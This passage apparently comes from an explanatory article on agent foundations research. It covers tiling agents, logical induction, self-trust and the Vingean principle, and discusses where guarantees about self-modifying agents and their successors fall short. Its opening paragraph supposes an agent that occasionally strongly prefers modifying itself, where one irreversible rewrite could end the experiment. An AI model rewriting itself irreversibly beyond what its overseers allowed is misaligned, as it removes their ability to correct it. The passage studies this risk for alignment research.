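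An average of this kind can tend to zero despite harmful exceptions. If the agent strongly preferred a modification only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average would still tend to zero, although there would be 1,000 such rounds among the first million. One irreversible rewrite could be enough to end the experiment. The second condition is also unavailable to an agent that acts only once. The results assume that the modified agent keeps using the same system of probabilities, so they do not cover a successor that reasons in a new way.

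That system of probabilities comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), whose method suits agents that cannot settle every mathematical question. Levine contrasts it with bounded proof search, which determines only whether the required statement has a proof within the budget. A logical inductor gives each sentence a probability between 0 and 1, treated as the price of a share in a market, and revises these probabilities as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems.

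A logical inductor has a form of self-trust. Its current expectation of a quantity is roughly its current expectation of the value it will assign at a chosen later date. If its later self will predictably give a series of sentences probability 0.9, it learns to give them that probability now. This resembles the step from "A0 proved it" to "it is true", but it is only approximate and holds in the limit. The theorems don't establish how soon a particular agent can rely on it, and the agent can make a finite number of serious errors before then.

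Demski says in *Seeking Collaborators* that this has so far achieved only limited results for tiling. The existing result shows that an agent based on logical induction comes to prefer its own choices to those of any program it can efficiently simulate, but only over a fixed number of steps. Each further step relies on one more approximation, and if the number of steps grows with time, the approximations may not all become accurate soon enough. The restriction to programs the agent can simulate also conflicts with the Vingean principle that a parent should not have to predict its successor's moves.
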